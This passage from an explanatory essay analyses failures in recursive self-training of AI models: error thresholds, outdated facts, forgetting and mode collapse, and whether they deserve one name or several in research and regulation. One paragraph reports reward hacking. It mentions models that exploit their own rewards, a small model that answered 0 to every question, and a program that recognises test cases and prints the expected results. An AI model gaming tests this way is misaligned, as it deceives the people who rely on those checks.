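The sharp rise comes from a threshold. While the mistake is rare, each generation multiplies its frequency by about $1.1(1-\alpha)$. This factor is below 1 only if human recipes make up more than about 9 percent of the training set. With a smaller share, the mistake becomes more frequent each generation until it is common.

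Le's trigram models showed no such threshold for rare words, since even 10 percent fresh text preserved about half of them. A developer who chose the share of fresh text by tracking how many rare words survive could therefore set it too low to limit an error.

Keeping every old batch works well against a slow-growing mistake like this one. After 100 generations, the mistake would appear in about 1.5 percent of the accumulated recipes and would still be increasing very slowly. If each batch had replaced the last, it would appear in 99 percent of the latest batch.

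### When a cure for one effect worsens another

Retained data instead introduces errors when facts change. If a tenth of the facts change each generation, only about 35 percent of an archive's facts are still correct after ten generations. The archive that preserves the caraway rye also preserves the old addresses, and without dates, the training data doesn't show which texts are still true.

Inherited weights create a similar conflict. In Le's experiment with 30 percent fresh text, models that inherited their predecessor's weights recalled far more addresses than models that restarted from the pretrained weights, but they also gave more outdated answers after people moved.

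The inheriting models were still more accurate than the restarted ones at every rate of moving, although their advantage shrank from 46 percentage points when nobody moved to 17 when 40 percent of the people moved in each generation. Inheriting was better than training only on fresh text when nobody moved, but slightly worse when 10 percent moved.

The conflict worsened when fresh text was scarce. With 10 percent fresh text and 40 percent of people moving, the inheriting models gave a correct address 9 percent of the time and an outdated one 20 percent.

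Inheriting weights can also reduce one kind of degradation while worsening another. It preserved addresses that the models had learned during the loop, but eroded their pretrained knowledge of rare words.

Selecting outputs with a verifier can also reduce variety, even when it improves average quality. Le cites earlier work in which repeatedly keeping the highest-scoring outputs had this effect.

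Separate mechanisms can also make each other worse. Le simulated a model that learns each fact from nine statements and repeats the majority answer. When a fact changes, the model keeps giving the old answer until most of the statements are new. If 5 percent of facts changed in each generation, keeping accuracy at 70 percent required 32 percent fresh text. A model that gave each answer in proportion to how often it appeared needed only 12 percent. Changes in the facts made the old answers outdated, and majority voting made them harder to correct.

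### Similar failures outside recursive self-training

Catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old skills while learning new ones, can happen even when people wrote all the training text. To separate it from damage by synthetic data, researchers can repeat the training with human text alone. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* makes this comparison by training a model repeatedly on the original biographies, without any generated ones. Any loss in that model can't be due to synthetic data. But forgetting and damage by synthetic data can occur together. Le attributes the erosion of rare words in the inheriting chains to forgetting, even though those chains trained mostly on model output.

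Mode collapse affects generative adversarial networks (GANs), which consist of two neural networks trained against each other. One makes pictures and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. In mode collapse, the first network produces only a few of the many kinds of picture in the training set. The result resembles a late stage of recursive degradation, but it can happen in a single training run with plenty of real data. If a developer then trained a successor only on those pictures, recursive self-training would begin with the other kinds already missing, and the successor would lack them too.

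Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the intended task. It overlaps with error reinforcement when the score comes from the model itself, as when the small Qwen model answered 0 to every question. Chen and colleagues also report that models which reward themselves learn to exploit their own judgements. But reward hacking can also occur when the loop has outside correction, if that correction has a gap. For instance, a model can write a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected results. Conversely, a misconception can spread through ordinary imitation, with no reward to exploit.

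Some loops run through a model's context, the text it is currently working from, without retraining. *Context Collapse* uses its title phrase to describe how this text can deteriorate during a long chain of reasoning. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so an early mistake can influence everything after it. Deleting the text removes the damage, because the weights haven't changed. This process shares some mechanisms with recursive self-training but is not an example of it. Guo and colleagues cite experiments in which models with fixed weights learned from one another's examples in context and ended up with degenerate vocabularies.

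Each effect resembles a different known process, which is further evidence that there are several phenomena. The chance loss of recipes resembles the loss of genetic variants in a small population, and the spread of a rewarded mistake resembles reward hacking. Outdated facts can occur without recursive training, since a model trained once on human text from 2022 will also give old addresses.

### What each choice of name costs

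Brigandt, in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About 'Natural Kinds'*, argues that we should study any classification together with the human aims behind it, including ethical and political ones. *Grounded Functionality Account of Natural Kinds* (2019) adds that a classification should achieve its purpose because of how the world is, not merely because of how we think about it. By these standards, a common name is useful for prevention, since a loop without outside correction is more exposed to all three effects, but separate names are useful for diagnosis and repair, because the causes differ.

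Using a single name makes results look more general to researchers than they are. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports that accumulating data "precludes collapse" in a mathematical setting based on bell curves, where collapse means shrinking variance and the loss of tails. A reader who also uses "collapse" for outdated facts could wrongly conclude that accumulating data will keep a model up to date. Xie and Hu make such misunderstandings easier by listing biased selection, biased sampling and drift in a model's own labels as consistent mechanisms of one collapse.

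Using separate names also has drawbacks. Researchers who study only rare words may recommend a remedy without checking whether it preserves outdated facts or lets errors through. If one field studied majority voting and another studied changing facts, few people would notice how voting makes outdated facts harder to correct. Papers on related problems would also be harder to find.

If policy-makers treat these failures as one phenomenon, they may adopt a single rule for all of them, such as a limit on the share of synthetic training data. That limit would rule out a chess program that learned entirely from its own games, even though the rules of chess correct its mistakes. It would also allow a medical model trained only on human textbooks from twenty years ago, whose knowledge would be out of date. Requiring developers to preserve archives of human text would help protect small languages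 from losing rare words, but it wouldn't stop a model from learning to reward its own mistakes.

Rules that treat the effects separately would be longer and more expensive to follow. A regulator might have to ask for tests of rare knowledge, persistent errors and current facts, and for a description of what can overrule the model's judgement. A developer could also emphasise its best test result. A single alarming name is easier to explain to the public, but a regulator couldn't tell from it which of these tests to require.
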